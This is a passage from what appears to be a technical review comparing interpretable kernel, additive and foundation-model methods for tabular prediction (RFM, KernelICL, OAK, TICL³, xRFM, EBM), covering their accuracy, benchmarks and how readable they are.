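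More is known about the later rounds when the predictor is linear. In *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) studied problems such as filling in the missing entries of a table whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns. They showed that the linear RFM is a version of iteratively reweighted least squares, which fits a ridge regression, increases the penalty on weak directions and fits again, so the older method's convergence guarantees apply in a range of settings. The analysis assumes noiseless measurements, which the model fits exactly.

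Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, extended the analysis to noisy data and a ridge penalty. Their inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With unlimited data, each direction of the target then evolves separately. If its true strength is s and its current fitted strength is a, the next fit gives

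s·a/(a + λ)

where λ is the ridge penalty and a very small smoothing constant is left out. For true strengths of 3, 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the rounds are:

| True strength | First fit | Second fit | Third fit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.48 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |

The first fit is ordinary ridge regression, which keeps every direction. Repeated reweighting converges to the fit given by an ℓ₁ penalty with a threshold of 0.5, which selects among them.

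Cheng and colleagues prove that when the target depends on only a few directions, the matrix learned from n examples differs from this ideal by an amount of order √(d/n), so four times as much data halves the error. The error does not build up over the rounds, even though every round uses the same data. No comparable result covers all the rounds of a nonlinear RFM on the correlated inputs typical of tabular data.

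### Corrupted arithmetic tasks

The proofs show that learned kernels can find the right features under favourable conditions. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025), a master's thesis, tested them under less favourable ones. The tasks included adding and multiplying whole numbers modulo 61, keeping only the remainder after division by 61. The models trained on half of all pairs of numbers and predicted the results for the other half. On clean data, RFMs solve such tasks as well as neural networks do.

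Pasternak then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' fell quickly. With 32% of the labels corrupted, the RFM's accuracy was 68 percentage points lower than the network's.

To find the cause, Pasternak took the features from the first layer of a network trained with 16% corrupted labels and used them in an ordinary kernel regression. The regression was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level and did better than the network. Kernel regression could therefore cope with wrong labels if it had good features, and the RFM's weakness was mainly in learning them. Uneven sampling of the number pairs also hurt RFMs much more than networks. With uneven sampling, accuracy depended mostly on how many different pairs were in the training set.

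The thesis proposes a modified RFM that transforms the labels with the inverse of the kernel matrix before fitting, averages the AGOP over several rounds and uses a larger ridge penalty. On noisy labels, these changes closed an average of 64% of the gap to networks, and the modified RFM performed about as well as networks until about 14% of the labels were wrong. When Pasternak encoded each number by its remainders after division by several small numbers, all the models did poorly on some tasks, but the modified RFM beat the network in five of six comparisons.

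Some of the improvement may come from the difference in ridge, which was 0.00001 in the standard RFM and 0.01 in the modified one. With almost no ridge, a kernel model fits wrong labels closely, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of the change to the labels. Pasternak also reports the highest test accuracy that each model reached during training, which overstates the performance of any model whose accuracy fluctuates. The networks were small, and the tasks have an exact mathematical structure that few real datasets have.

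Kernel regression on the network's features was the most accurate model in the noise experiments. Its formula is as explicit as any other kernel model's, but its inputs are the outputs of hidden neurons, so an AGOP computed on them would rank directions with no plain meaning.

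## Controlled experiments: adding or removing one transparent part

Several recent methods, like Pasternak's kernel regression on network features, combine a neural network with an explicit formula, which makes it possible to compare two models that differ in only one part. Apart from chance, any difference in their accuracy is due to that part. Unrelated models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a single part.

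A network trained to feed one kind of output layer will usually do worse when that layer is swapped for another, until the network adapts. The version with the transparent part therefore needs retraining, and the version without it should get the same retraining.

### A kernel as the last layer of a foundation model

A tabular foundation model is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) pretrained on a very large number of datasets, most of them synthetic. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the labels of other rows without further training. TabICL, one such model, first processes each column, then combines the columns within each row, and then relates each row to the labelled ones. The result for each row is an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. A small neural network called the head turns the embedding into class probabilities.

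Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced this head with a kernel. Their method, KernelICL, predicts with

f(x) = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ

where yᵢ is the label of training row i. The weight wᵢ is the kernel similarity between the embeddings of x and row i, divided by the sum of the similarities to all training rows.

These weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted vote, unlike in kernel ridge regression. If three patients with labels 1, 0 and 1 have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, they contribute 0.5, 0 and 0.25 to the predicted probability of 0.75.

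Miftachov and colleagues distinguish four levels of interpretability, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0: Opaque | None |
| 1: Mechanistic | The prediction is a weighted average of training labels |
| 2: Geometric | Training rows and new rows go through the same embedding |
| 3: Distance-based | The weight depends only on the distance between embeddings and falls as it grows |

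TabICL's embeddings do not meet the level 2 requirement. It processes labelled rows as context and unlabelled rows as queries, so two identical rows can have different embeddings, and the distance between embeddings means little. KernelICL solves this by passing the training rows through the last stage a second time, as queries. This added 9% to 16% to the running time on the benchmark below, and it doubles embedding time on very large tables.

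The method works with three kernels. The dot-product kernel, exp(γqᵀk) for embeddings q and k, is the one transformers use internally, and it reaches level 2. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖q − k‖²), reaches level 3. The nearest-neighbour kernel, which gives equal weight to a fixed number of closest rows and none to the rest, also reaches level 3.

Miftachov and colleagues fine-tuned TabICL together with the new head on 320,000 synthetic datasets. The nearest-neighbour version reuses the embedding trained for the Gaussian kernel, because selecting neighbours is not differentiable. As a control, they fine-tuned TabICL in the same way with a neural head. They tested all versions on 55 real two-class datasets with 645 to 109,099 rows.

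| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 passes | 83.33% |
| TabICL, single pass | 83.05% |
| Fine-tuned, neural head | 82.91% |
| Fine-tuned, dot-product kernel | 82.88% |
| Fine-tuned, Gaussian kernel | 82.87% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest-neighbour kernel | 82.79% |

In the matched comparison, a kernel head lowers accuracy by between 0.03 and 0.12 percentage points. The Gaussian version is 0.46 points behind the best TabICL result. Only 0.04 points of that gap come from the kernel, while 0.28 come from using one pass instead of 32 and 0.14 from the fine-tuning.

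Miftachov and colleagues avoided averaging over passes to preserve interpretability, so anyone who does the same also loses those 0.28 points. This loss may be avoidable, because an average of 32 weighted averages is itself a weighted average. The example weights would therefore remain explicit, although they would no longer correspond to distances in a single embedding.

The paper also reports no statistically significant difference between KernelICL and the foundation models. This adds little evidence that their accuracy is similar, because a difference counts as significant only if the mean ranks among 14 methods are at least 2.68 apart. By that standard, the Gaussian version does not differ significantly from CatBoost either, although CatBoost's mean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. (CatBoost is a popular boosted-tree method, which sums many small decision trees, each correcting the errors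 of the earlier ones.) The close averages in the matched comparison are better evidence.

The shared embedding, one of the transparency requirements, improved accuracy. Without it, the Gaussian version scored 82.44% instead of 82.87%, and the other two versions also did slightly worse.

### How many examples a prediction uses

Explicit weights are of little use to a reader if thousands of them matter. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with the perplexity of the weights,

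exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

which can be read as the effective number of examples behind a prediction. If k examples share the weight equally, the perplexity is k. For weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 it is 2.83, a little below three because one example counts for more than the others. Dividing by the number of training rows gives a share that is comparable across datasets.

| Version of KernelICL | Effective share of training rows | Mean accuracy |
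|---|---|---|
| Dot-product, tuned scale | 28.81% | 82.88% |
| Gaussian, tuned scale | 28.63% | 82.87% |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned number | 11.89% | 82.79% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.28% | 81.28% |

A share of 29% would be about 140 rows in the smallest dataset and about 24,000 in the largest, too many for anyone to review to check one prediction. Five cases are manageable, but with only five the method scores 1.6 points worse than the matched neural head. The method therefore doesn't achieve the near-zero loss in accuracy and the short list of examples in the same setting.

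The short version still classifies well, with almost the same mean accuracy as CatBoost (81.47%). A user can choose a point in between by changing the scale after training. The Gaussian and dot-product versions come close to the neural head's accuracy when they spread their weight over 20% to 60% of the rows. Below 10%, the nearest-neighbour version is the most accurate of the three.

Much of this accuracy comes from the learned embedding. With equally short lists, nearest-neighbour prediction is about five points more accurate in the embedding than on the raw inputs. Miftachov and colleagues also added 18 columns of noise to simple artificial problems with two informative inputs. Kernels on the raw inputs became much less accurate, while KernelICL stayed about as accurate as TabICL.

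The embedding is still opaque. A doctor can see which five patients determined a prediction, but the formula does not show why they count as similar. Miftachov and colleagues examined this on a diabetes dataset with 154 test patients. For each input, they measured the average distance between a patient and the five neighbours, relative to the average over all inputs. Moving from the raw inputs to the embedding reduced this relative distance from 1.21 to 0.59 for glucose and from 1.17 to 0.81 for body mass index, but increased it from 0.71 to 1.11 for insulin and from 0.71 to 1.18 for skin thickness.

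Glucose and body mass index are leading risk factors for diabetes, so the choice of neighbours is medically plausible. Accuracy was also higher, at 75.3% compared with 68.8%, a difference of ten patients. But this was a post hoc study of one embedding on one dataset, and a user would have to repeat the study for every new table.

The weights also do not show the effect of removing a particular row. TabICL's last stage uses the labelled rows to compute every embedding, so removing one row can change the weights on all the others.

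### Restricting a Gaussian process to low-order effects

KernelICL keeps a network inside the model, but a similar test is possible without one. One can fit a GP either with the orthogonal additive kernel (OAK), which splits a prediction into a unique set of effects, or with a Gaussian kernel on all inputs. Lu and colleagues compared the two on ten datasets used by Duvenaud and colleagues, each with 208 to 8,192 examples. They also fitted Duvenaud's additive kernel, whose terms are not unique. In five-fold cross-validation, they found no significant differences in accuracy among the three kernels.

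In the regression problems, OAK could use interactions of every order, so this result alone does not show that a version with few terms is accurate. Lu and colleagues therefore ranked the fitted terms by Sobol index and measured the test error using the top term, the top two, and so on. They found that pumadyn needs only three of the 255 terms. None of the regression problems needed interactions of more than three inputs.

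The number of terms a reader has to interpret also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Without OAK's usual transformation of the inputs, accuracy was about the same, but the models tended to need more terms, especially on a dataset of house prices.

The additive structure can also save computation. Analysts often fit a GP to a large dataset by summarising the training data with a small set of "inducing points". On pumadyn, OAK needed fewer of these than a Gaussian kernel to reach the same or a lower error.

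Lu and colleagues next compared OAK with other methods on 24 regression and 29 classification datasets.

| Model | Mean regression error | Median regression error | Mean classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | 0.475 | 0.376 | 87.2% |
| Standard sparse GP | 0.478 | 0.397 | 85.9% |
| Support vector machine | 0.484 | 0.419 | 85.7% |
| Boosted trees | 0.455 | 0.343 | 87.0% |
| Neural network | 0.445 | 0.361 | 86.3% |

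OAK did slightly better than the sparse GP, its closest match, on every measure in the table. In regression, the neural network and the boosted trees were more accurate than both. OAK's mean error was about 7% higher than the network's and 4% higher than the trees'. In classification, OAK had the highest mean accuracy, though boosted trees had a slightly higher median.

The support vector machine, trees and network ran with scikit-learn's default settings, while OAK learned its kernel settings from each dataset. If all the models were tuned equally, OAK might lose its lead in classification and fall further behind in regression. The results are good evidence that the additive structure loses little accuracy compared with other GPs, but weaker evidence about how much it loses compared with the best opaque models.

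### Two larger tests of the additive kernel

Lu and colleagues also tested OAK on two larger classification problems, allowing only main effects and pairwise interactions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The SUSY dataset contains five million particle-physics events with eight inputs. The task is to identify events that produce supersymmetric particles, which some theories predict. OAK had an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.867 for the best neural network, 0.856 for a second network and 0.852 for a GP with a Gaussian kernel. OAK reached its best performance with ten terms, five of them pairwise interactions. The main effects of missing energy and one particle's momentum together explained about 70% of the variance of the model's output.

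Restricting the kernel to low-order effects seems to have improved the GP by 0.013. But Lu and colleagues ran only OAK. They took the other models' scores from an earlier paper that used the same training and test split, so differences in fitting may explain part of the gap.

The second problem was to predict from ten inputs which customers would leave a bank. OAK and TabTransformer, a neural network for tables, both had an AUC of 0.856, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had 0.853. The difference is too small to matter, since scores varied by 0.005 to 0.009 between cross-validation splits. OAK needed only about five terms. Four were main effects, including age and whether the customer actively used the account. The fifth was an interaction between these two inputs. Among inactive customers, older ones were more likely to leave, while among active customers, younger ones were.

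With the interaction included, the model predicts that older active customers are more likely to stay than the main effect of age alone suggests. A bank that acted only on the main effect might therefore try hardest to retain these customers.

### A linear formula for each case

OAK gives the effects of inputs but does not use a foundation model, while KernelICL uses one but gives only a list of examples. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, used a foundation model to find a separate linear formula for each new case. Their method, TICL³, has four steps:

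1. TabICLv2, a newer version of TabICL, computes class probabilities and an embedding for every training row. It does this in five parts, so that a row's own label never affects its result.
2. A linear model shared by all cases learns to reproduce these probabilities from the inputs.
3. For each new case, the method finds the 400 training rows with the most similar embeddings and fits a second linear model to the shared model's errors on them. More similar rows get more weight.
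4. The sum of the two linear models is the formula for that case.

Both linear models have a squared penalty and an ℓ₁ penalty, which sets some coefficients to zero. An input's contribution is its combined coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the training average. Suppose the shared coefficient for glucose is 0.10, the local correction is −0.04 and the patient's glucose is two units above average on the model's scale. The combined coefficient is then 0.06, and the contribution is 0.06 × 2, or 0.12. The score for the class is exactly equal to a baseline plus all the contributions. The method then clips the scores to between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to 1.

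Eisenberg and colleagues compared TICL³ with TabICLv2 on four benchmark collections, using at most 1,600 training rows from each dataset. TICL³ was less accurate on all four, by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. In the most closely matched comparison, on 69 datasets where both methods used a single pass of the foundation model, TabICLv2 scored 87.1% and TICL³ scored 85.6%. A faster version with 30 neighbours instead of 400 scored 86.1%.

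Using a linear formula for each case therefore lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points in this comparison. Limiting KernelICL to five neighbours lowers it by a similar amount, though the datasets and foundation models differ. TICL³ still had a higher mean accuracy than the best tree-based method on all four collections. On 119 regression datasets, TICL³'s average error was 0.515 standard deviations of the test labels, compared with 0.482 for a single pass of TabICLv2 and 0.537 for the best tree-based method.

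On ten datasets, TICL³'s shared linear model alone scored 76.1%, and adding the local model raised this to 89.9%. The local model alone scored 90.2%, so the shared model added no accuracy. But with the local model alone, every coefficient was zero for 32% of the cases, leaving them without an explanation. Adding the shared model gave every case a nonzero explanation.

A variant that fits up to 64 regional models in advance illustrates the same problem. On the 69 datasets it was as accurate as standard TICL³, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two versions. But in a test on real data, the variant's coefficients were all zero for 44% of cases. For these cases, the prediction depends only on where the embedding places the case, and the formula gives no information about the inputs.

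### What the local formula leaves out

Even a formula with nonzero coefficients does not show how the inputs affected the choice of neighbours, the fitted coefficients or the final rescaling. An input can therefore have a coefficient of zero and still affect the prediction. In one of Eisenberg and colleagues' artificial problems, the label depends on x₁x₂ when x₁₁ is negative, and on the squares of four other inputs otherwise. If all the neighbours of a case have negative x₁₁, then x₁₁ may have almost no weight in the local formula, although its sign determines which rule applies.

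With artificial problems of this kind, one can check whether the coefficients identify the relevant inputs. The F1 score for this check is 1 if a method selects exactly the right inputs and 0 if it selects none of them. Across four problems, TICL³ averaged 0.54, the best result among the models that are interpretable by construction. LIME, a post hoc method, averaged about 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. TICL³'s coefficients show exactly how it calculated its output, but in this test they were a worse guide to the process that generated the data than LIME's explanation of TabICLv2, an opaque model.

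Eisenberg and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the linear score and TabICLv2's prediction. It is the product of two quantities. One limits how much the shared model's error on the new case can differ from its errors on the neighbours. The other is

1 + d/√r

where d is the distance between the case and the weighted average of its neighbours, and r is the strength of the squared penalty. With the paper's main settings r is 0.0075, so at a distance of 1 the second quantity is about 12.5. The guarantee is weak for cases that are not close to the centre of their neighbourhood, and the benchmark results are more informative about accuracy.

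The same benchmarks included KernelICL, which performed less well than Miftachov and colleagues had found. It was 0.5 to 4.7 points less accurate than TabICLv2, but the comparison was not matched because KernelICL used the older TabICL and fixed settings (20 neighbours, or a fixed Gaussian scale) instead of tuned ones. Each method looks better in the paper that introduced it, the bias Billa and colleagues warned about.

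### Extracting a kernel from a network

KernelICL and TICL³ both need the foundation model's embedding for every prediction. One could instead run the network once, extract an explicit kernel and make all predictions with that kernel. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on synthetic datasets from a chosen distribution to predict from labelled examples in context. Many tabular foundation models are prior-data fitted networks, but this test used a small one trained on one-input curves drawn from GPs with random kernels.

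Their decoder is a second, smaller network that reads the internal state of the first. It divides the range from 0.5 to 3 cycles per unit of x into 50 bins. For each bin it predicts whether the data contain a frequency there, its exact position μ and its spread σ. By Bochner's theorem, the detected frequencies define a kernel, which is a sum of damped waves:

k(x, x') = Σ exp(−2π²σ²(x − x')²) cos(2πμ(x − x'))

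If the data come from a wave with two cycles per unit, the decoder should find a single frequency with μ close to 2. With σ = 0.05, the kernel is then a cosine with a period of 0.5 whose amplitude falls by only about 1% over the first period. A GP with this kernel makes the predictions.

The kernel shows which frequencies are present and how sharply defined they are, but not how strong they are relative to one another. Sharma and colleagues prove that a single normalised curve cannot reveal the overall scale of the weights. They estimate that scale separately. They also simplify by giving all detected frequencies equal weight, which the proof does not require.

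They compared the decoded kernel with its source network on curves from five types of GP, with 50 labelled points per curve. The table also includes random Fourier features, which approximate a kernel with 128 random waves, with the kernel's settings refit for every curve. Errors are mean squared, multiplied by 1,000.

| Kernel behind the data | Decoded kernel | Source network | Random Fourier features |
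|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.1 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Periodic | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Gaussian × periodic | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| One spectral component | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| Four spectral components | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.4 |

Replacing the network with an explicit kernel raised the error by 7% in the best case and almost tripled it in the worst. The kernel therefore lacks some of what the network uses to predict.

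The results against fitted baselines were mixed. Sharma and colleagues also tested deep kernel learning, which trains a small network and a GP together for each curve. The decoded kernel had a lower error than both baselines on the periodic and product kernels, but up to about twice their error on the other three. It took about 4 milliseconds per curve, while the baselines took 0.76 and 0.92 seconds. It had the best average score for predicted probabilities among these three methods, although it nearly tied with deep kernel learning on the product kernel. Fitting a kernel to the periodogram, the classical estimate of how strong each frequency is, gave errors 17 to 78 times as large.

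When Sharma and colleagues gave the decoder the internal state of an untrained network, the error of the decoded kernel rose about a hundredfold, so the information comes from what the network has learned. The network is a convenient source for the kernel but not a necessary one, because a decoder trained directly on the raw data recovered kernels about as well, although two of its three training runs failed.

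All of these accuracy tests used synthetic data, and the formula above can represent only shift-invariant kernels. The decoder did worse on kernels unlike those in its training data. When the data came from a Gaussian kernel, a second version of the decoder, which sees 16 curves from the same GP, had about 36 times the error of a GP with the correct type of kernel. For most additive kernels with five inputs, its error was two to three times that of a GP with the correct type, but for periodic ones it was 37 times as large.

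Sharma and colleagues describe the decoder as a diagnostic tool, not a replacement for the network. The GP that uses the decoded kernel has an explicit formula, but the kernel is a post hoc explanation of the network, and the gap in error indicates how much that explanation leaves out.

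## Benchmarks: kernel and additive models on tabular data

Benchmarks cover many more methods and datasets than controlled experiments do, but how the methods rank depends on the evaluators' choices.

### What a ranking depends on

The way a benchmark combines results from many datasets can change which method comes out ahead. If method A has errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on three datasets, and method B has errors of 0.11, 0.21 and 0.10, A wins twice and has the better average rank, but B has the lower average error (0.14 against 0.20). Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, and they can change when other methods are added or removed. Many benchmarks use the geometric mean of the errors, which falls by the same proportion whether an error of 0.4 or one of 0.04 is halved. They often add a small constant such as 0.01 to each error first, so that a few near-zero errors do not dominate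 the mean.

Model rankings also depend on the choice of datasets. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (Gerber and Lloyd, 2026) compared eight models that run without a graphics processor. A network of Gaussian radial basis functions had the best average rank on 42 datasets with continuous labels, but came fifth on 13 datasets whose labels were ratings, counts or coarse measurements.

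Tuning can even reverse a ranking, as happened with the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the usual reference among modern additive models. An EBM adds up one curve per input and a surface for each of a selected set of input pairs. It learns these with boosted trees, each of which uses only one input or one pair. The trees for each input add up to a single step-shaped curve, so the number of trees doesn't affect how easy the model is to read. Its predictions have the same form as those of an additive kernel model with interactions limited to pairs, though an EBM is not itself a kernel model.

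IGANN is an additive model that learns its curves with a neural network. The paper that introduced it found that it could outperform EBM, but Billa and colleagues found that EBM was often more accurate. They attribute the difference to the earlier paper's settings, which did not allow EBM any pairwise interactions.

### xRFM: a tree of kernel machines

Among kernel methods, some of the best benchmark results belong to xRFM, which Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, built from the recursive feature machine (RFM). An RFM repeatedly fits a kernel model and uses its AGOP to reweight the inputs. It becomes very slow beyond about 70,000 rows, and it learns one set of important directions for the whole dataset. xRFM addresses both problems by dividing the data:

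1. Fit an RFM for one round on a random sample of the rows.
2. Take the leading eigenvector of its AGOP, which is the direction along which the predictions change most.
3. Project every row onto this direction and split the data at the median.
4. Repeat on each half until no part has more than 60,000 rows, then fit a separate RFM in each part, or leaf.

The splits divide a dataset of 150,000 rows into four leaves of 37,500 rows each. A new case follows the splits to one leaf, and only that leaf's model makes the prediction.

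Beaglehole and colleagues also changed the kernel. The Gaussian kernel is unaffected when both inputs are rotated together, so it takes no account of the fact that each column of a table has its own meaning. Their kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−(|x₁ − x'₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d − x'_d|ᵖ)^(q/p) / L^q)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls, and tuning selects the powers p and q. With p below 2, the columns are no longer interchangeable with mixtures of columns. Tuning also decides whether to use the full AGOP or only its diagonal, which rescales the inputs without mixing them.

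Beaglehole and colleagues tested xRFM mainly on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets, where they compared it with 31 other methods. Four of these only do classification, so the regression comparison includes the other 27. The table gives results for some of the methods on the 100 regression datasets. The error is the root-mean-square error, measured in standard deviations of the label and combined across datasets by geometric mean. The normalised error sets the best method on each dataset to 0 and the worst to 1.

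| Method | Average rank | Error | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 4.70 | 0.311 | 0.036 |
| TabPFN-v2 (foundation model) | 6.55 | 0.323 | 0.067 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 7.79 | 0.336 | 0.053 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 8.20 | 0.329 | 0.076 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 10.6 | 0.355 | 0.071 |
| Kernel ridge regression, fixed kernel | 12.3 | 0.373 | 0.102 |

xRFM came first on all three measures. Second place went to TabPFN-v2 on two of them and to CatBoost on the third. TabPFN-v2 was at a disadvantage on large datasets because it received at most 10,000 training rows, and it ran without tuning. xRFM's error was about 17% lower than that of kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel, which is good evidence that a kernel method for tables needs to adapt to the task.

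The original RFM did well on older tabular benchmarks, but xRFM was significantly more accurate on the TALENT regression datasets. Beaglehole and colleagues also compared the two on the seven largest TALENT datasets, where xRFM has to split the data at least once, and xRFM had lower error on five. All seven are classification tasks, so xRFM's first place in regression seems to come from the improved kernel machine and its tuning rather than the tree.

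Beaglehole and colleagues report that xRFM placed third on the 200 classification datasets. They also divide these datasets into four groups by the number of classes or rows, and xRFM has the best or second-best average rank in every group. On the 93 two-class datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN-v2 had an average rank of 5.0, compared with 8.8 for xRFM. On the 27 larger two-class datasets, xRFM ranked better, averaging 6.0 to TabPFN-v2's 10.9.

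A third test used the 17 largest datasets in the meta-test collection, with 70,000 to 500,000 rows each. xRFM ranked first of eight methods in regression and second in classification by average percentage improvement over a simple neural network. It had the lowest error on five of the seven regression datasets. Its largest advantage was on simulated wave energy, with an error of 0.002, compared with 0.025 for the simple network and 0.092 for XGBoost. An improvement that large raises the average considerably. In classification, xRFM had the highest error of all eight methods on two particle-physics datasets, Higgs and MiniBooNE.

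### Where the methods stand on TabArena

TALENT has no EBM, so it provides little evidence about additive models. TabArena includes an EBM and rates methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of about 91%. It fixes the score of a random forest with default settings at 1000. Beaglehole and colleagues used TabArena-Lite, a version with 51 datasets that needs less compute. The scores below are from 2025 and are for tuned models that average predictions from several settings, except for AutoGluon, which combines many kinds of model.

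| Method | Regression (13 datasets) | Two classes (30) | More classes (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 1779 | 1501 | 1521 |
| RealMLP | 1721 | 1461 | 1359 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1602 | 1398 | 1418 |
| xRFM | 1563 | 1310 | 1357 |
| CatBoost | 1558 | 1364 | 1441 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 1377 | 1313 | 1419 |
| EBM | 1133 | 1296 | 1168 |
| Linear model | 485 | 960 | 752 |

In regression, EBM had a lower Elo than a tuned random forest (1193), and its Elo implies that it would beat xRFM on only about 8% of datasets. In binary classification, EBM and xRFM scored almost the same. The best method on each dataset averaged 15% lower error than EBM in regression and 14% lower in binary classification. It averaged 5% and 12% lower error than xRFM. EBM was therefore about equally far from the best method in both settings, while xRFM was further from it in binary classification and lost most of its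 advantage over EBM there.

xRFM's score depends much more on tuning than EBM's does. On two-class problems with default settings, EBM scored 1238 and xRFM scored 943, below the default random forest. Tuning a single model raised xRFM's score to 1251 and EBM's to 1254. Someone with no time to tune would do much better with EBM on these problems.

The foundation models' rankings are harder to interpret. TabPFN-v2 had the lowest error on four of the 13 regression datasets but an average rank of only 19, probably because it supports at most 10,000 rows. TabICL only does classification, so its regression entry repeats the default random forest's scores. On binary classification, it scored 1393 without tuning, about the same as tuned LightGBM. The tables do not include the newer TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2.

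xRFM did better on TALENT than on TabArena, and Beaglehole and colleagues investigated why. When they limited TALENT to the datasets that are also in TabArena, xRFM still came first in regression and in two-class problems, so the choice of datasets is not the explanation. They suggest that TabArena's stronger competitors, different tuning and different accuracy measures may be responsible.

### What is readable in an xRFM

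Each xRFM prediction is a sum of up to 60,000 kernel terms, one for each training example in the leaf, so a reader has to interpret the model using the splits and each leaf's AGOP.

The splits are also hard to read, because each one tests a weighted sum that may include every input. Beaglehole and colleagues tried splitting on one input at a time, as an ordinary decision tree does, and found no loss of accuracy. On seven large regression datasets, the error was 0.341 with single-input splits and 0.344 with weighted sums, and on twelve classification datasets it was the same to three decimal places. However, both versions averaged predictions over several leaves, so a prediction no longer came from a single leaf.

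The AGOPs are more informative. In one artificial problem, the label depends on inputs 1, 3 and 5 when input 0 is positive, and on inputs 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. xRFM split on input 0 and found the right three inputs on each side. A single RFM would only identify all seven inputs as relevant. In taxi-tip data, pickup location was important in one leaf and much less so in another.

Other examples are plausible but harder to check. For house prices in California, the AGOP gave most weight to longitude, which Beaglehole and colleagues connect with distance to the coast. For breast cancer, the most important input was the average number of concave points on the cell outlines, which earlier medical research had linked to malignancy. A sensible choice of input is only weak evidence for a method, since other importance measures might pick the same one. Beaglehole and colleagues say that the AGOP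 still has to be compared with Shapley values, gradient-based scores and tree-model importance scores.

xRFM's scores belong to the full sum of kernel terms, and nobody has measured how well a person or a simpler model could predict from the AGOPs alone. These benchmarks are strong evidence that a kernel method can be among the most accurate on tables, but they do not test a version that a person can read in full.

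### Sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets

Billa and colleagues tested only readable methods, running nine on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 two-class datasets. Their results can therefore help someone choose among readable models, but cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead of an opaque one. Of the methods they tested, only nearest neighbours is closely related to kernel methods.

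In regression, the models ranked in a clear order, with EBM first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with IGANN and a sparse polynomial model. Decision trees, nearest neighbours and the linear models came last. This order changed little when Billa and colleagues tested the models on a range of label values missing from the training data, although decision trees and the polynomial model did relatively worse.

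The classification methods had no stable ranking. EBM had a small lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was clearly worst, but the others overlapped. Dataset properties such as size and how close to linear the data are predicted which regression method would do better. They were almost useless for predicting which classifier would, so the only way to choose a readable classifier may be to try several.

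Comparisons within one family of models come closer to measuring how much sparsity reduces accuracy. Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression. GOSDT, a method that searches for the best small decision tree, produced much smaller trees than the standard method and was only slightly less accurate, but it took about a hundred times as long to train. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets, but its ranking fell as the number of rows grew. Giving it more time did not help, and Billa and colleagues suspect that the cause is its strong bias toward short formulas. This fits the theory of Dziugaite and colleagues, in which a constraint reduces accuracy more as data accumulate.

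Billa and colleagues cite Kruschel and colleagues' *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), which focuses on additive models, as evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They also note that interpretability is hard to score, since decision trees scored low on that study's criteria.

### Polynomials and Gaussian bumps

Gerber and Lloyd compared nine models, including opaque baselines, on 55 regression datasets, with separate data for tuning and testing. Two of the models are closely related to the kernel and spectral methods in this report.

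The first fits Chebyshev polynomials, a fixed basis that starts with 1, x and 2x² − 1. It gives each input a curve made of these polynomials, optionally adds products of pairs of inputs, and fits all the coefficients by ridge regression. With ten inputs and polynomials up to degree 5, there are 51 terms for the curves and constant and 45 for the pairs. A person can plot these as ten curves and 45 simple surfaces. (The products need not average to zero on real data, so the split into effects is not automatically the functional ANOVA.)

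The second is the network of Gaussian bumps. It resembles a Gaussian kernel model but uses only 40 to 200 bumps by default on most datasets. Each bump has its own width for each input, so a network with ten inputs and 40 bumps has 400 widths. The network sums far fewer terms than kernel ridge regression, but every term still combines all the inputs.

| Model | Average rank among eight | Average adjusted R² |
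|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bumps | 3.20 | 0.74 |
| Tree with polynomials in its leaves | 3.25 | 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 3.47 | 0.74 |
| Chebyshev polynomials | 3.95 | 0.71 |
| EBM without interactions | 4.24 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 4.40 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 6.51 | 0.67 |
| Ridge regression | 6.98 | 0.58 |

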